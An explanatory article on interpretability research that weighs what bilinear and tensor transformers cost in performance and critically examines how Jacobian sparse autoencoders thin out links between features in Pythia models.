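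There is little evidence for larger models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that the method scales to language models, but the one they tested has two attention layers, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, of which about 2.1 million only translate between tokens and vectors. Their three other experiments use a single bilinear layer. They did not test a network that stacks bilinear MLPs or combines them with attention.

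### The same algebra for the dictionary

The latents of a sparse autoencoder can also be quadratic functions, which leaves the model itself unchanged. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) trains autoencoders that reconstruct all the products xᵢxⱼ of an activation vector's entries instead of the vector itself. At a width of 1,024 there are about a million such products, but an element-by-element product of two matrices, much like the one in tensor similarity, gives the training error without listing them. The latents can respond to curved arrangements of activations, such as a circle of tokens that begin a year. Since x and −x have the same products, the autoencoder can't distinguish them.

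The weights again allow an exact comparison. Two of these autoencoders, trained from different random starts on activations from the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, were more than 99% similar as whole maps. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* also compared individual latents, using a newer Qwen model. Whole autoencoders with similar sparsity penalties agreed more than 90%, but individual latents agreed only 15% to 50% across penalties. Exact algebra therefore doesn't solve the problem that made interaction tables depend on the choice of dictionary. The paper suggests asking which set of latents is most interpretable, rather than which is true. These autoencoders also describe only what a layer's activations contain. Dooms and Gauderis list tracing features from layer to layer as future work.

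### What Riggs still can't read

Riggs, a senior author of the tensor similarity paper, has trained tensor transformers and has access to all of these tools. In 2026 he said that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer even as small as GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters, and therefore couldn't present such models as a safer alternative to standard ones. He was also finding it very hard to reverse-engineer a single language task and some toy algorithmic tasks.

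One obstacle Riggs describes is that the χ-net algorithm leaves fewer directions at each connection, but the remaining ones are densely linked between layers, so it is hard to explain a later feature in terms of a few earlier ones. Rotating the directions can make these links somewhat sparser, but only to a point, because the directions have to stay at right angles to one another. Riggs has also struggled to find any decomposition whose parts have a clear meaning. He regards tensor transformers as the easy case, and concludes that researchers who can't solve a problem on them are confused about something more fundamental than the architecture.

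## What does a model lose by using bilinear parts?

Making a transformer bilinear involves removing the nonlinearity from its gated MLPs and replacing its softmax attention. Removing the nonlinearity raises the loss only slightly in the comparisons published so far. Replacing softmax attention raises it more, and researchers have measured that increase only in fairly small models.

### Shazeer's eight layers

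The first comparison predates the interest in interpretability. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained the same transformer with eight kinds of feed-forward layer. The models learned to fill in missing pieces of web text, and Shazeer then fine-tuned each one on benchmarks of language understanding (GLUE and SuperGLUE) and question answering (SQuAD). Because gated layers have a third weight matrix, he cut their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameters and computation equal. These are the results for six of the layers, with the loss on unseen text in the first column:

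| layer | loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GLU (sigmoid) | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU (ReLU) | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| SwiGLU (Swish) | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
| GEGLU (GELU) | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 | 83.55 |

SwiGLU lowered the loss by 0.041 compared with ReLU, and the bilinear layer lowered it by 0.029. The multiplication alone therefore accounts for about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement. The original GLU, which passes one projection through a sigmoid, did worse than the bilinear layer.

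Shazeer ran the full training once per layer type, but repeated a shorter version four times to see how much the results varied. SwiGLU's standard deviation across the shorter runs was 0.010, nearly as large as its 0.012 lead over the bilinear layer after full training. The benchmark scores are noisier and don't rank the layers consistently. The bilinear model matched ReLU on GLUE and had the best exact-match score on SQuAD.

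*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) also found an advantage for gated layers. Models of 223 million parameters reached a final loss of 1.806 with SwiGLU and 1.832 with ReGLU, compared with 1.865 for a standard transformer.

Nobody has a good explanation for why gated linear units work well. Shazeer credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Without a theory, only experiments can show whether the bilinear layer's small deficit would stay small in a large model.

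### Equal data and equal time

Pearce and colleagues compared three gated layers in six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. Their losses were:

| | bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| same number of epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The bilinear model does worst of the three when all are trained on the same amount of data, but they are practically level when trained for the same amount of time, because the bilinear model got through its training steps faster. In the time the bilinear model needed for its full run, the SwiGLU model saw less text and reached only 1.336 instead of 1.321.

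Pearce and colleagues describe the bilinear layer as 6% less data efficient, because SwiGLU reached the same final loss in 6% fewer epochs. A bilinear model therefore needs about 106 stories for every 100 used to train a SwiGLU model. The two models reached almost identical losses when trained for equal time, so a SwiGLU step must have taken roughly 6% longer.

That speed advantage may not last. For each token, one of these MLPs performs about 3.1 million multiplications in its three matrices and evaluates Swish 2,048 times. Swish adds negligible arithmetic, so the extra time probably comes from moving numbers in and out of memory. Pearce and colleagues note that fused kernels, programs that perform several operations in one pass, might change the result. In the 2021 comparison, SwiGLU models completed only about 2% fewer steps per second than standard transformers.

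With well-optimised software, the bilinear layer would probably keep most of its 6% penalty. The penalty would also apply to computation, because the model has to process the extra text. Pearce and colleagues say their findings held at every size they tried, but they give figures only for this size.

A small difference in loss can also matter much more in a large model. On TinyStories, the gap between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU is 1.2% of the loss. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, an ungated alternative, in much larger transformers. Squared ReLU fell further behind as the compute budget grew, until the gap reached 1% of the training loss, which the paper equates to 20–25% of pretraining. Loss falls slowly late in a long training run, so making up even a small difference takes a lot of computation. Squared ReLU isn't a bilinear layer, so this doesn't prove that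 the bilinear layer's deficit would grow too, but it is a reason not to assume that a 6% penalty at 30 million parameters would still be 6% at 30 billion.

### Four models with 500 million parameters

In 2026 Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. He counted the batches of text each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Using bilinear MLPs made practically no difference, but using bilinear attention slightly increased the number of batches. The model with both changes needed about 4% more batches than the standard one.

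The true penalty is probably larger than 4%, because the second set of queries and keys in bilinear attention added about 10% to the parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training this larger model on 4% more batches takes about 14% more computation.

Riggs tried differential attention as a fairer baseline, since it is a softmax design that also uses extra queries and keys. In published results it needed about 36% fewer training tokens, but in his setup it did about 100% worse than ordinary softmax. He suspects the model's size, poor settings or a bug. It is therefore unclear how well softmax would do with the same additional parameters.

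Other parts of the setup favoured softmax. Riggs used public training code that others had tuned for softmax attention in models the size of GPT-2 small. At that size, his bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs attributes the improvement at 500 million parameters to the tuning rather than to bilinear models benefiting more from scale. Two sizes with unequal tuning can't establish a scaling law, and he hasn't tried to fit one.

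He also left speed out of the comparison. Softmax attention ran much faster because an optimised kernel exists for it, so he treated every training step as taking the same time.

Allowing for all this, Riggs estimates that his bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. The range is his personal judgement, not a statistical interval. He considers the design one of the crudest possible and expects that more efficient ones exist. He has since given a conservative figure of 90% of a normal transformer's efficiency. The estimate covers models that still normalise their queries and keys, so nobody knows how much worse a completely polynomial language model of this size would be.

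### Picking out one token

Softmax is good at concentrating attention. Suppose a query has a score of 10 with one earlier token and a score of 5 with each of 999 others. The exponential makes the high-scoring token's weight 148 times as large as any other, so that token gets 13% of the attention. Squaring the scores instead makes its weight only four times as large, and its share falls to 0.4%.

A softmax head can sharpen its attention pattern by using longer query vectors. In a bilinear head, longer queries multiply every weight by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same. A bilinear head can give a token zero weight only by making one of its two dot products zero.

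Riggs finds that bilinear attention produces denser patterns than softmax attention, and he expects the two kinds of attention to differ more than the two kinds of MLP. Denser patterns also make a head harder to read, because more tokens contribute to its output.

The exponential in softmax attention equals the sum 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 and so on, where s is the score. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) starts from a simpler attention without the exponential and adds these terms one by one. Performance rose smoothly, and with terms up to the tenth power the difference from softmax was negligible. In versions that first transform the queries and keys separately, extra terms helped but never matched softmax. Bilinear attention uses only a product of two scores, so it has no terms corresponding to powers above the second.

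A tensor transformer could include higher powers, since they are still polynomials. But each additional factor raises the degree of the attention layer by two, which makes the expanded formula even longer.

### A limit on rank

Bilinear attention can also produce only a limited variety of patterns. If queries and keys have d entries, the two scores behind each weight combine into a single dot product:

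(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂)·(k₁ ⊗ k₂)

where q₁ ⊗ q₂ lists all d² products of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂. Stacking these lists for all tokens gives two matrices, Q̃ and K̃, with d² columns each. The full table of weights is Q̃K̃ᵀ, so its rank can't exceed d². Before the causal mask removes the later tokens, every token's attention pattern is therefore a weighted sum of at most d² basic patterns.

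In the extreme case, d = 1, all tokens must divide their attention in the same proportions. Softmax does not have this restriction. If the queries and keys are both 0, 1 and 2, exponentiating their products gives the rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 2.7, 7.4) and (1, 7.4, 54.6), none of which is a linear combination of the other two.

The rank limit has no effect on texts shorter than d² tokens. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a small language model whose heads have 32 dimensions, which allows a rank of 1,024, and it processes only 512 tokens at a time. If such a model does worse than a softmax one, the cause must be something else, such as its denser attention.

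### Long texts

The limit on rank makes the head faster to compute on long texts. Without a mask, the head's output is Q̃K̃ᵀV, where V holds the value vectors. Computing the table of weights Q̃K̃ᵀ first takes work proportional to n²d for n tokens. Multiplying K̃ᵀ by V first avoids the table and takes work proportional to nd³, which grows only linearly with the length of the text. A causal model can do the same by keeping a running total of K̃ᵀV over the tokens so far.

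The linear form needs less arithmetic once the number of tokens exceeds the square of the head dimension. This threshold is 4,096 tokens for a head dimension of 64 and about 16,000 for a dimension of 128. Riggs mistakenly gives 1,600 for the second case.

In *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention*, Gelada, Buckman and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of a similar form of attention that squares a single score instead of multiplying two different ones. On texts of 65,536 tokens, it processed 3.3 times as many tokens per second as FlashAttention, a highly optimised program for softmax attention, with a head dimension of 64, and 8.6 times as many with a dimension of 32. The crude estimate n/d² predicts ratios of 16 and 64. Gelada and colleagues say their program uses the hardware less efficiently than FlashAttention, and they expect better engineering to increase the advantage. On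 short texts, the ordinary form is faster.

Bilinear attention would gain somewhat less than squared attention. Squaring produces each product of two different key entries twice, so at dimension 64 a program needs to store only 2,080 of the 4,096 products. Bilinear attention uses two different key vectors, so all 4,096 products can differ.

The running total is also a memory of fixed size, with d³ numbers per head, or about 2.1 million at dimension 128. Softmax attention keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Kumar, Buckman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers*, tested how a fixed-size memory affects models similar to GPT-2 small. Squared attention fell further behind softmax as they lengthened the training texts from 256 to 8,192 tokens. Attention with the fourth power of the score fell behind much less,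 even on texts of up to 65,536 tokens, but its memory took up 14 gigabytes, compared with 39 megabytes for squared attention.

A learned gate that discards old information closed the gap with softmax. However, the gate uses a sigmoid, which isn't a polynomial, so a tensor transformer that used it would lose some of its exactness. The models in Kumar et al. and Gelada et al. also divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, which bilinear attention doesn't do, so their results are indirect evidence about it. The limit on memory does apply to bilinear attention as well.

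Gelada and colleagues found that, with gating, squared attention reached a lower loss than softmax attention for the same amount of computation on texts of 65,536 tokens. They add that such long texts were a poor use of computation on their dataset, where nearby words matter most. They also expect softmax attention to overtake squared attention given enough training, because softmax attention has a larger memory.

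### Fading out the gate

Training a large bilinear model from scratch is expensive, so Pearce and colleagues tried converting an existing one. TinyLlama-1.1B, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, uses SwiGLU, whose Swish function has an adjustable setting β:

Swish(v) = v × sigmoid(βv)

TinyLlama's activation function is v · sigmoid(βv), with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid equals one half for every input, so the function reduces to v/2, which is linear, and the layer becomes bilinear. The researchers lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of FineWeb text, then trained the model on another 280 million. As a control, they gave the original model the same training with β kept at 1. The bilinear model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, and the gap was still shrinking.

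The control is essential, as an earlier experiment by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg shows. Their losses on unseen FineWeb text were:

| model | additional training | loss |
|---|---|---|
| original TinyLlama | none | 2.559 |
| control | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

TinyLlama had originally trained on a different mixture of text, so any further training on FineWeb lowered its loss. Without the control, it would have looked as if removing the nonlinearity had improved the model. The control stopped improving after 105 million tokens, while the bilinear model was still improving at 500 million. Setting β to zero at the start led to the same loss as fading out the gate gradually.

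The conversion needed only one GPU and 400 million tokens, about 0.01% of the three trillion used in TinyLlama's original training. It is harder to judge whether the result is good enough. The 0.05 difference in loss is about 2% of the total, and *Training nGPT* equates a relative gap half that size with 20–25% of pretraining. Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule in the later experiment and expect a better one, or longer training, to reduce the difference. They report no benchmark scores for the converted model. Its attention still uses softmax, so the conversion gives an exact table for each MLP but does not make the whole network a polynomial.

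### Does the converted model explain the original?

A table of interactions from the converted model is exact for that model only. How much it reveals about the original depends on how much the conversion changed, and the change to each hidden unit is large. With β = 1, Swish splits into two parts:

Swish(v) = v/2 + (v/2) tanh(v/2)

The conversion removes the second part. At v = 4, the unit's gate falls from 3.93 to 2. At v = −4, it goes from −0.07, which is nearly closed, to −2. A unit that contributed almost nothing there now contributes strongly, with the opposite sign to its contribution at v = 4. Further training has to compensate for this, but it rewards the model only for predicting text well, not for preserving the original model's computations.

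Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn that converting a model to a bilinear one may alter its knowledge and circuits unpredictably. They recommend using the bilinear model and studying it in its own right. That avoids the problem only for people willing to deploy the converted model.

Two models can make equally good predictions by different means, so even closing the gap in loss wouldn't show that the converted model computes in the same way as the original. Removing matching features from both models and comparing the effects would give better evidence. The published work on TinyLlama doesn't include this test or a decomposition of the converted weights. Until someone runs such a test, an interaction found in a converted model is at most a hypothesis about the original, which researchers would have to check by intervening on the original itself.

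### No larger models yet

As of December 2026, the largest published bilinear language model appears to be TinyLlama, converted in 2024, and the largest trained from scratch appear to be Riggs's. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite "mounting evidence" that bilinear models can be competitive with the best architectures, but the works they cite are by Shazeer and by Pearce and colleagues. They also argue that bilinear models would be useful test beds for interpretability even if they never matched standard models.

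Evidence is scarce partly because few people work on the question. Riggs spent about $500 on computing for all his experiments, and he guesses that only four or five people work on these models full time. If there were a hundred researchers, he would want a few of them to study scaling laws, but for now he thinks learning to read existing models is more important.

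## How do Jacobian sparse autoencoders thin out the links between features?

Bilinear layers reduce performance somewhat, and their tables apply only to networks that contain such layers. Farnik and colleagues instead left ordinary MLPs unchanged and trained pairs of Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs) to make each output latent depend on only a few input latents.

They explain the aim with a comparison to computer code. A function with five arguments is usually easy to follow, but one with 32,000 is nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument has a clear name. Ordinary SAEs supply the names without reducing the number of arguments. Farnik went further in *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post that announced the work in February 2025. She argued that if no description of a language model has sparse links between its parts, then interpretability is "almost certainly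 doomed", and that handing the research to a more capable AI wouldn't help because its explanations would be just as tangled. She labelled this part of the post as speculation.

### Two dictionaries around a frozen MLP

Farnik and colleagues train two TopK SAEs at the same time, one on the vectors x that enter an MLP and one on the vectors y that leave it. The MLP f stays frozen. Decoding the input latents, running the result through the MLP and encoding what comes out gives the output latents:

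s_y = f_s(s_x) = e_y( f( d_x( TopK(s_x) ) ) )

Here s_x and s_y are the lists of latent activations, d_x is the input SAE's decoder, and e_y is the output SAE's encoder, which includes its own TopK step. The function f_s is therefore the MLP rewritten in terms of latents. Its Jacobian J has one entry for every pair of latents:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂s_y,ᵢ / ∂s_x,ⱼ

This is the rate at which output latent i changes as input latent j changes, which is what earlier sections called dependence. The training loss is

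L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

The two MSE terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors, and the last term is an L1 penalty, a sum of absolute values. At most k² entries of J can be nonzero on a token, so dividing by k² turns the sum into an average over pairs of active latents. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this average relative to the reconstruction errors. With λ = 0, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs independently.

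The penalty can remove links without changing the MLP's weights, by changing the directions of the latents. Suppose that, in some plane, the MLP doubles every vector. If the input and output latents have the same two perpendicular directions, the Jacobian is [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and the absolute values of its entries add up to 4. If the output latents are turned by 45 degrees, the Jacobian becomes [[1.41, 1.41], [−1.41, 1.41]], with a sum of 5.66, and each output latent depends on both input latents. The penalty therefore favours the aligned dictionary, provided that it reconstructs the activations about as well.

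Training could also lower the penalty without making J any sparser. Halving the output encoder's weights halves every entry of J, and doubling the output decoder's weights then restores the reconstruction. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling all decoder directions to length 1 after each training step, as is common with SAEs.

Farnik tried about a dozen penalties and slightly preferred SCAD, which penalizes small entries much as the L1 norm does but stops growing once an entry is large. The paper uses L1 because it is simpler.

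### From a trillion entries to a thousand

Computing J directly takes too much memory. For a model of width 1,000 and SAEs with 32 latents per dimension, each token has a Jacobian of about 32,000 by 32,000. The Jacobians for a training batch of 1,000 tokens have about a trillion entries in total, which would fill about four terabytes at four bytes each.

TopK removes nearly all of the links between features. Only k latents are active on each side, so only k × k entries of the Jacobian matter. With k = 32, that is 1,024 entries per token instead of a billion. On the output side, the encoder's TopK step sets inactive latents to zero and keeps them there under small input changes, so their derivatives are zero.

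The function f_s starts by applying TopK to its input, s_x. This doesn't change s_x, which already has at most k nonzero values, but it does change the derivatives. Without this step, J would include the effect of slightly switching on an inactive input latent while leaving the others on. That would make k + 1 latents active, which the SAE can never produce.

These derivatives hold the set of active output latents fixed, but Li found that switching off a single latent usually changes which latents are active at the next layer.

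The remaining entries have a simple formula. A GPT-2-style MLP multiplies its input by W₁, applies a nonlinearity σ to each hidden unit and multiplies by W₂. By the chain rule,

J = (E W₂) · diag(σ′(z)) · (W₁ D)

E contains the rows of the output encoder for the k active output latents, and D contains the columns of the input decoder for the k active input latents. The vector z holds the hidden units' values before the nonlinearity, and σ′(z) holds the slope of the nonlinearity at each value. W₁D gives how strongly each active input latent drives each hidden unit, and EW₂ gives how strongly each hidden unit affects each active output latent.

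The formula needs three matrix products, one in each pair of brackets and one to join the results. The diagonal matrix only rescales the hidden units. Automatic differentiation, the standard way to get derivatives in machine learning, would take k backward passes through the layer.

This formula doesn't cover gated linear units (GLUs), which most recent language models use. Farnik and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend. The algebra is simple, since the product rule gives one term for each of the two factors, but the links might not become as sparse. A commenter on the forum post pointed to evidence that transcoders work less well on gated MLPs and suspected that JSAEs might have the same problem.

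### A small case

Take an MLP with three hidden units, and a token on which two latents are active on each side. The columns for the input latents are the entries of W₁D, and those for the output latents are the entries of EW₂:

| hidden unit | drive from input latent 1 | drive from input latent 2 | slope | effect on output latent 1 | effect on output latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
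| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

In matrix form, the calculation is

J = [[1, 0, 2], [0, 1, 0]] · diag(1, 0, 0.5) · [[1, 0], [3, 1], [0, 2]] = [[1, 2], [0, 0]]

Input latent 1 reaches output latent 1 through hidden unit 1, with strength 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Input latent 2 reaches output latent 1 through hidden unit 3, with strength 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. Output latent 2 depends only on hidden unit 2, whose slope is zero, so it has no links on this token. The absolute values of the link strengths add up to 3 and k² is 4, so the penalty is λ · 3/4.

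Suppose the same latents are active on another token, but the slope of hidden unit 2 is 1. The Jacobian is then [[1, 2], [3, 1]] and the penalty is λ · 7/4. A link that is missing on one token can therefore be strong on another. Training averages the penalty over many tokens, which favours links that are weak on most tokens.

The penalty also doesn't depend on how the links are distributed. The Jacobians [[1, 2], [0, 0]] and [[1, 0], [0, 2]] have the same penalty, but in the first, one output latent has two links, and in the second, each output latent has one. Farnik and colleagues want every output latent to depend on few input latents, but the loss only limits the total strength of the links.

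### Why the MLP gets its real input

Farnik and colleagues first followed the definition of f_s literally, feeding the input SAE's reconstruction x̂ into the MLP and training the output SAE on the result. Training was unstable because the output SAE's data shifted whenever the input SAE changed. Early in training, x̂ was still meaningless, so the output SAE had nothing useful to learn from, and the Jacobian penalty passed the instability back to the input SAE.

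They therefore fed the MLP its true input x. Both SAEs then train on activations that really occur in the model, which Farnik and colleagues also consider more faithful to it. (The formula for this set-up in the paper has a slip: it encodes x with the output SAE, where it should encode y.)

The Jacobian is derived using slopes σ′(z) computed from the reconstruction x̂, but the MLP now runs on x. With a smooth nonlinearity such as GELU, the two inputs give slightly different slopes, and the difference grows with the reconstruction error.

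### Results on the Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained most pairs of SAEs on 300 million tokens of the Pile, with 32 active latents in each SAE. For the 410-million-parameter model, each SAE had 64 latents per dimension, or about 65,000 in total.

In their main comparison, at layer 15 of that model, they measured what share of the 1,024 possible entries exceeded various small thresholds over 10 million tokens. The share was far lower for JSAEs than for ordinary SAEs. They needed thresholds because the penalty weakens most links between active latents but makes none exactly zero. Anyone who wants a short list of links therefore has to decide which ones are weak enough to ignore.

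In layer 15 of the largest model, the typical pair of latents had an average absolute Jacobian entry of about 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reached 0.40, nearly 600 times as much. The typical value was 0.0045 in the layer the paper examined in the 160-million-parameter model and 0.0087 in the smallest model. The paper often counts entries above a threshold of 0.01, which is close to the typical value in the smallest model but about 15 times the typical value in the largest, so the counts are hard to compare between models.

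The coefficient λ sets how strongly training favors a sparse Jacobian. Small values produced SAEs much like ordinary ones, and values above 1 made every measure of quality worse. In between, Farnik and colleagues found values that made the Jacobian much sparser and reconstruction only slightly worse. The best value was about 0.5 for the 410-million-parameter model and about 1 for the smallest model.

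Nearly all the decline in quality occurred in the output SAE. When choosing λ, the researchers judged quality by a loss score averaged over the two SAEs. If the input SAE is almost unaffected, the average reflects only about half of the output SAE's decline, so the best trade-off looks somewhat better than it is for anyone who needs good output latents.

Farnik and colleagues leave the cause to later work, but one possible cause is that the penalty shrinks the output encoder, which makes the output latents too weak to reconstruct y properly. Of the four weight matrices in the two SAEs, only the output encoder and the input decoder appear in the closed form. The input decoder's directions must keep length 1, so only the output encoder can shrink to lower the penalty.

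The trade-off also varied by layer. With the same settings in every layer, reconstruction was generally worse in the middle of the model than near the beginning or end, and the researchers suspect that each layer needs its own tuning. Increasing either the number of latents or k improved reconstruction. However, adding latents also left more of them that never activated, and the number of these inactive latents grew faster in the output SAE.

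The Jacobian penalty adds only about 9% to training time. On Pythia-70m, with 100 million tokens and one consumer graphics card, a JSAE pair took 72 minutes to train on average. A single ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so two trained one after the other would take 66. Without the closed form, training the JSAE pair would have taken much longer.

These measurements show that the Jacobian entries became small and that each SAE still reconstructs its own activations, but not that the model would still work without the weak links. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a toy model and found that JSAEs did 8.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs on its overall score.

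### Smaller or sparser?

An L1 penalty shrinks the Jacobian's entries, which can reduce the number above a fixed threshold. By that count, the Jacobian could look sparser even if every link had weakened by the same factor, which would leave their relative strengths unchanged.

Farnik and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered it with a family of norms. The Lp norm of a list of numbers raises each absolute value to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the largest entries count for more, and the L∞ norm is simply the largest absolute value. If all entries shrink equally, all the norms fall by the same factor. If only the small entries shrink, the norms with low p fall and those with high p hardly move. An invented Jacobian with nine entries shows the difference:

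| entries | L1 | L2 | L4 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 4, eight of 1 | 12 | 4.90 | 4.03 | 4 |
| all halved | 6 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 2 |
| one of 4, eight of 0.25 | 6 | 4.06 | 4.00 | 4 |

The two altered versions have the same L1 norm and, at a threshold of 0.6, the same count of one entry. Only the higher norms differ, because the large entry stayed large in one version and shrank in the other.

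In layer 4 of Pythia-70m, averaged over a million tokens, the real Jacobians became slightly smaller, but most of the change was the kind shown in the last row. This is a good answer for that layer, but it would be more convincing if the main comparison used a measure that doesn't depend on scale. In her post, Farnik suggests dividing each Jacobian by a high norm before counting, but she says this causes its own problems and leaves the choice of a proper measure to later work.

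### Scores for single latents

Sparse links between latents are of little use if nobody can interpret the latents. Farnik and colleagues tested interpretability with an automatic method called fuzzing. One language model reads the passages that activate a latent most and writes an explanation. Another model then sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges, from the explanation, whether the latent is active on those tokens. JSAE latents scored about the same as ordinary ones in all the layers tested. In her post, Farnik adds that they may have been slightly better, though the difference may not be statistically significant.

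Other work from the same group limits what these scores can prove. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Although these models had learned nothing, the SAE latents often scored about as well as those from trained models. Scores were close to chance in a separate control that kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that no token had a stable representation.

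The latents of the random models mostly responded to one token or a few, which makes them easy to explain whatever the network does with them. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which doesn't raise the fuzzing score. The score separated trained from random models better at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion, so the result for the smallest JSAEs is stronger evidence than the score's general record suggests.

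The scores suggest that the penalty didn't make individual latents harder to describe. They don't measure whether the latents matter to the model's computation or how the latents are linked.

### Trained and random networks

Farnik and colleagues also took the idea for a control from the work on random transformers. If sparse links reflect something the model has learned, they should be harder to find in a network with random weights. To test this, the researchers trained both kinds of SAE on Pythia models before and after re-initialising the weights, and compared the shares of large entries.

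The trained networks had sparser Jacobians in every comparison, though the difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs. JSAEs made the Jacobians sparser in both kinds of network, but the relative improvement was much larger in the trained ones. If the method could impose sparse links equally well on any network, the improvement should have been similar in both.

According to the abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in July 2025, sparsity "appears to be a property that LLMs learn through training". The plain-language summary for the same conference, written for a wider audience, makes the stronger claim that the wiring of the random networks "stayed dense". The penalty had some effect on the random networks too, so the data show a difference of degree.

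A commenter on the forum post raised a more serious problem. If training only made the MLP's output ten times smaller, every entry of the Jacobian would also shrink tenfold and fewer would exceed the threshold, although the computation would be no sparser. The Lp norm results don't resolve this, because they are for JSAEs versus ordinary SAEs, not trained networks versus random ones.

How the random weights are chosen matters here. Heap and colleagues drew each random matrix with the same mean and variance as the trained one, which preserves the overall size of the weights. Farnik and colleagues say only that their networks were randomly re-initialised. Even with matched weights, the Jacobians could differ in scale, because more of a trained network's hidden units may be where the nonlinearity is flat, and those units add nothing to the Jacobian.

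The commenter suggested reporting a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms, but pointed out that this wouldn't fully solve the problem. If someone doubles all activations along the direction of one output feature and retrains the SAEs, the matching output latent and its links become twice as strong, while the links of other latents stay the same. The ratio therefore changes even though only the units of the computation have changed.

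Farnik agreed with much of this. She thought the L2 norm was unsuitable because it depends too much on the many small entries, and considered L4 or L∞ more promising. She also accepted that the comparison with random networks needed more data, but said she hadn't prioritized it because she didn't see it as a central claim. Yet the comparison is one of the main findings in the abstract and the paper's main evidence that JSAEs find learned structure. It gives some support to that conclusion, but without a measure that separates scale from sparsity, it doesn't establish how much of the difference between trained and random networks is due to sparsity.

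### What the strongest links connect

Farnik and colleagues also looked at individual links. For each model they ranked pairs of latents by their average absolute Jacobian entry and examined the top 32. They present five from layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter model:

| input latent responds to | output latent responds to | largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| the token before "'t" in contractions ("didn", "isn") | the same | 0.40 |
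| "there" (weakly), a following "may" or "would" (strongly) | both | 0.33 |
| parts of German names | the same | 0.28 |
| "non-" | the same | 0.25 |
| food service | the same | 0.23 |

The latents are easy to describe, but the links between them explain little. In four of the five cases, one description fits both latents, so the link shows only that the MLP's output contains information already in its input. None of the examples shows several input latents producing an output latent with a new meaning, which is what a reader would expect from the comparison with a five-argument function.

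The penalty may encourage this, since the simplest way to give an output latent few links is to choose one that mirrors a single input latent. But pairs of ordinary SAEs may have similar links at the top of their rankings, and the paper doesn't compare them. Another commenter on the post suggested a useful baseline that matches each output latent with the most similar input latent without computing gradients. For links like these, the baseline might do nearly as well.

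A link can also rank high by Jacobian entry and still contribute little to the output, because the entry is a slope and an input latent's contribution is roughly that slope times its activation. In one passage with "didn't", the input latent reaches 19.4 and the slope is 0.40, so the contribution is 7.7. The output latent reaches 6.2, so this link alone could account for all of its activation. In a passage containing "there was nothing else", the slope is 0.33, but the input latent reaches only 0.57, so it contributes at most 0.19 while the output latent reaches 4.7. There, one of the strongest links in the layer accounts for about 4% of the output latent's activation, and the rest must come from other latents or from constants.

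In a sample of 10,000 tokens from the smallest model, the correlations between a Jacobian entry and the activations of its two latents were mostly about 0.1, although Farnik and colleagues had expected strong links to go with strong activations. The two latents in most pairs are also active together too rarely for a reader to learn much about the pair. In the text used for the ranking, half of the layer 15 pairs that appeared at all were active together on six tokens or fewer.

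The researchers call the pairs generally interpretable, but say that interpreting them properly is "very subtle and complex" and leave it to later work. A reader of the forum post told Farnik that the paper would be much more compelling with a clear improvement on some measure of interpretability or a convincing example. She agreed completely and said there hadn't been enough engineering time. Pearce and colleagues, by comparison, did present one circuit, the negation circuit, in which two different features combine into a third.

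### The autoencoders or the model?

The most basic objection in the forum thread is that the method makes the autoencoders' computation sparse without changing the language model's own computation. The commenter asked why researchers shouldn't prune the model's weights instead, and nobody replied.

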